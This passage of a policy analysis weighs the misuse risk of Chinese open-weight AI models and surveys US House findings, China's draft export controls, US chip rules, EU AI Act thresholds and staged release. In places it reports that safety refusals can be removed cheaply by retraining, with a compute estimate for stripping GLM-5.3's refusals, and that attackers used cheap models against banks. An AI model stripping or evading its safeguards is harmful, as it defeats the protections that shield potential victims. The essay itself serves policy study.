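The answer therefore depends on what a ban would have removed. Without any cheap, capable AI model, the attacker would probably have reached fewer banks or taken longer. If DeepSeek had kept the weights private but still offered its own service, the attack might have gone ahead unchanged, because the reseller may have been using that service anyway. Removing only V4.1-Flash would also have achieved little while GLM-5.3 and older open-weight models remained available. One model can add almost no risk beyond that of similar models, even when the group as a whole adds a good deal.

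These estimates do not apply to biological weapons. A hacker can try hundreds of targets at little expense and see at once which attempts succeed, so a cheap model is useful even if it provides no new information. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs materials and laboratory skill, and each failed attempt takes time and money. Running a cheap model many times therefore helps them much less, and the marginal risk depends more on whether the model can give advice they could not find elsewhere.

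## What American and Chinese rules could still reach after release

A government can enforce a rule only against someone it can find. The attacker in the South Korean breaches probably went through a reseller, which the authorities could in principle question or shut down. But someone who runs a downloaded copy on their own machines may leave no sign of the model. In autumn 2026, the Chinese government and two committees of the US House of Representatives each proposed rules that affect Chinese AI models. Most of these rules would bind businesses that use the models or companies that export them, and few would affect a private operator who stays hidden.

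### The House inquiry and its findings

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party opened their inquiry in April 2026. The Homeland Security Committee's announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), listed DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax among the developers of concern. The committees wrote first to the rental company Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, and later questioned the delivery company DoorDash. They received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics.

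The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee published their report on 20 November, with five findings:

1. American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track.
2. Businesses choose these models for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply the training data.
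4. China promotes open weights deliberately to make other countries dependent, with state money behind the effort, and its developers have begun to charge.
5. The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

The companies' own answers support the first two findings. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so a regulator looking at payments to China would not see this use. Three companies are too few to show how common it is across the economy. The third finding is harder for outsiders to check, because the committees relied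 partly on classified material and consulted American developers that compete with the Chinese ones.

The committees compare dependence on Chinese models with dependence on network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress paid $5 billion to have removed. Replacing a model can also be slow. DoorDash estimated that it would take six months to replace one that it had built into a larger system. But a company that already runs Kimi K3 depends on Moonshot mainly for new versions, because Moonshot cannot withdraw the version the company already has.

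### Whom the recommendations would bind

The report makes 12 recommendations. The table lists the main ones, as described by the committees and *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), and whom each would mainly affect.

| Recommendation | Who would have to act | Before or after a Chinese model's release |
|---|---|---|
| Develop American open-weight models | American developers and the government | Independent of it |
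| Set a standard for where models come from | Business users | After |
| Create an AI bill of materials | Business users and their suppliers | After |
| Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Contractors and infrastructure operators | After |
| Evaluate Chinese models systematically | Government testers | Mostly after |
| Share threat information and strengthen defences | Government agencies and possible victims | After |
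| Penalise illicit extraction from American models | Chinese builders and their intermediaries | Before, for future models |

An AI bill of materials lists the models inside a product. Such lists are useful because anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it, rename it and build it into something else. Slashdot reported that Anysphere built its Composer 2 model from Moonshot's Kimi, which a customer could not tell from the name. If testers found a hidden flaw in Kimi, a power company with these lists would know which of its products to check. But the lists are reliable only if suppliers know where their models came from and report it honestly.

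American open-weight models would reduce dependence on China and avoid the political censorship that researchers found in DeepSeek R1. But operators could still remove their safeguards by retraining them, as the tests on Meta's Llama showed. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

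A criminal who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro in November and runs it on their own hardware has no federal contract to lose and sells no product that needs a bill of materials. An order to Hugging Face to delete the weights would not affect that copy. A law against possessing the model would be hard to enforce without a way to find copies, and someone who uses it to hack a bank is already committing a crime. Governments could require cloud companies to check who rents large numbers of accelerators. That might expose some private operators, but not those who own their machines or use a smaller model.

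Of the measures in the table, only sharing threat information works after release without anyone having to find the operator. If one bank shares the details of an attack, others can close the same weakness, whichever model the attacker used. This could help a good deal if Britain's NCSC is right that good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen.

Penalties for extraction act earlier, by making it harder for Chinese companies to train their next models on the outputs of American models. It is uncertain how much this would slow them, because distillation's role in K3's success is disputed.

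### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. In *Announcement No. 48* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce counts 23 of them as AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code. It would restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of security flaws in software, so exporters would need a licence.

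In a Q&A published the same day, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said that malicious groups could use AI malware technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. Officials in Washington have much the same concern. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the draft as also targeting the highest-ranked general models.

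Whether a restricted technology needs a licence depends on how it reaches foreign users:

| Route to foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights or research already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other installation on servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
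| API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Small version running on a user's device | Outside the controls |

The controls would therefore do little to restrict published weights. K3, K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 are already public and would fall outside the controls. A new release would count as an export, but the ministry says automatic licences would in practice let exports go ahead as soon as companies report them. A Chinese company that wanted to install a restricted closed model on one foreign bank's servers would need an ordinary licence. If it published the weights instead, the bank and anyone else could install the model.

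This is backwards as protection against misuse, but it fits China's industrial policy. President Xi Jinping said in July that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", as Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models*. One reason, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, is that developers around the world improve the models Chinese companies publish, which partly makes up for China's shortage of advanced chips.

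The ban on malware technology could be stricter, because an exporter normally cannot get a licence for a banned technology, automatic or otherwise. If a general model that can write malware counted as malware technology, the ban could stop China's strongest coding models from going abroad. That would be hard to reconcile with the ministry's promise that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. The ban more plausibly covers systems built for making malware, which would exclude models like Kimi.

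A duty to register exports took effect on the day of the announcement, although the public could comment until 15 November, and it lasts until the final catalogue replaces it. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. If it is, they must report the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the expected price. These reporting requirements suit a sale to a known customer better than the release of a file that anyone can download.

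A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights within about two weeks of that statement, so it also had to register if the model contained a listed technology.

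The draft applies to developers before release, when a rule can still affect every later copy, but for open weights it mostly collects information. Chinese officials had considered going further. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that they had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. They could return to the idea, and Stanford HAI warns that the Chinese government is not guaranteed to keep supporting open-weight development.

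### Chips and the next generation of models

The United States cannot order Moonshot to keep its weights private, but it can make the next model harder to train. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which let them use the chips without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule binds chip suppliers and data centre operators, and so affects model developers indirectly.

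Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). K2, K2.5 and K3 came out six months apart, so doubling that gap would make it a year.

Slower releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. Suppose every Kimi model is five months behind on the day it comes out. With releases six months apart, the newest Kimi is on average three months old and therefore eight months behind. With releases a year apart, it is on average six months old and eleven months behind. Less computing power might also make each model weaker at release, which would add to the lag.

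An attacker could still switch to whichever other company had most recently published the best model, so the rule has to slow the whole Chinese industry to have much effect. It does not make K3.1 Pro any less capable. It may also strengthen the case for publishing weights, since a company short of chips can let foreign hosts serve its models. Targeting a single builder has limits too, as Z.ai was already on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it, when it published GLM-5.3.

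### Modified models under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever the builder is based. It exempts builders of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Builders of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

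A common rule of thumb puts training at six calculations per token for each weight in use. K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so it would reach the threshold after

10²⁵ / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

Large models now commonly train on that much text or more, so K3 probably counts as a systemic-risk model.

Someone who modifies a model can also take on a provider's duties for the modification. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the line at one third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure for a systemic-risk model, the line is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Anthropic's testers needed about 2,200 accelerator-hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. If each accelerator managed 400 trillion useful calculations a second (an illustrative figure), the total was

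2,200 × 3,600 × 400 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²¹,

or about a thousandth of the line. The high line spares small companies that adapt a model for ordinary purposes. It also means that someone can remove nearly all of a model's refusals without becoming its provider under the Act.

### The case for openness and the dispute over bans

Most people who run a private copy do so for lawful reasons. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and the House committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. Private copies also let CAISI test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's cooperation and let academics trace censorship to R1's weights. Several hosts can compete to sell the same model, and a small company can build a product on it without paying for its own pre-training.

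These benefits were central to the debate in July 2026, when American companies could legally use Chinese models and increasingly did. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and Flo Crivello of the AI start-up Lindy publicly praised the models for reducing costs. That month the Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, widened their inquiry into the security risks of building these models into American products. One of their aides, quoted by Slashdot, said they were also examining whether America's own open-weight strategy was good enough. If it was not, businesses and defenders might have to choose between costly or restricted American models and cheap Chinese ones.

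Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, doesn't trust businesses to weigh the risks themselves. He told Smalley in November that they will always ignore security to save money up front. Nathan Lambert, by contrast, thinks the lack of known serious attacks using GLM-5.3 weakens the case for a ban.

The two sides are partly arguing about different dangers. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would address dependence on those models and the risk of hidden flaws, because regulators can inspect the companies involved. It would do little to stop criminals, who could keep their copies or use a foreign reseller, as the Korean attacker may have done. It would also take the models away from defenders like Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. The committees' narrower proposal would keep Chinese models out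 of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, where a hidden flaw could do the most damage, but leave Airbnb free to use Qwen.

### Staged and conditional release

A developer can release a model in stages, as a middle option between a ban and immediate publication. It first offers the model only on its own service, while government testers and chosen defenders find out what the model can do and fix the weaknesses the model finds. It then publishes the weights. Moonshot and Z.ai have already done a short version of this voluntarily, waiting eleven days to publish the weights of K3 and two weeks to publish those of GLM-5.3.

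A delay only gives defenders time, and two weeks is not much for a hospital that takes months to update its software. Conditional release would also require the model to pass a test. Because operators can remove refusals, testers would need to use a copy without them, ideally after training it further in hacking or biology, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If that copy exceeded a fixed limit, the builder would keep the weights private or filter the training data and try again. This would restrict even hidden operators, since they cannot run a model unless its weights have been published or stolen.

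China discussed something similar in mid-2026. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside the country, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. For open weights, the October draft is much closer to the lightest of these options.

Under a strict limit, researchers, small companies and defenders would lose private access to the strongest models, and the few companies that kept them would face less competition. A limit in one country would also achieve little if a developer in another published an equally capable model a month later. The United States and China would therefore have to agree on what to test and where to set the limit. In September, according to AsiaOne, they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, and talks on a limit could begin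 there.
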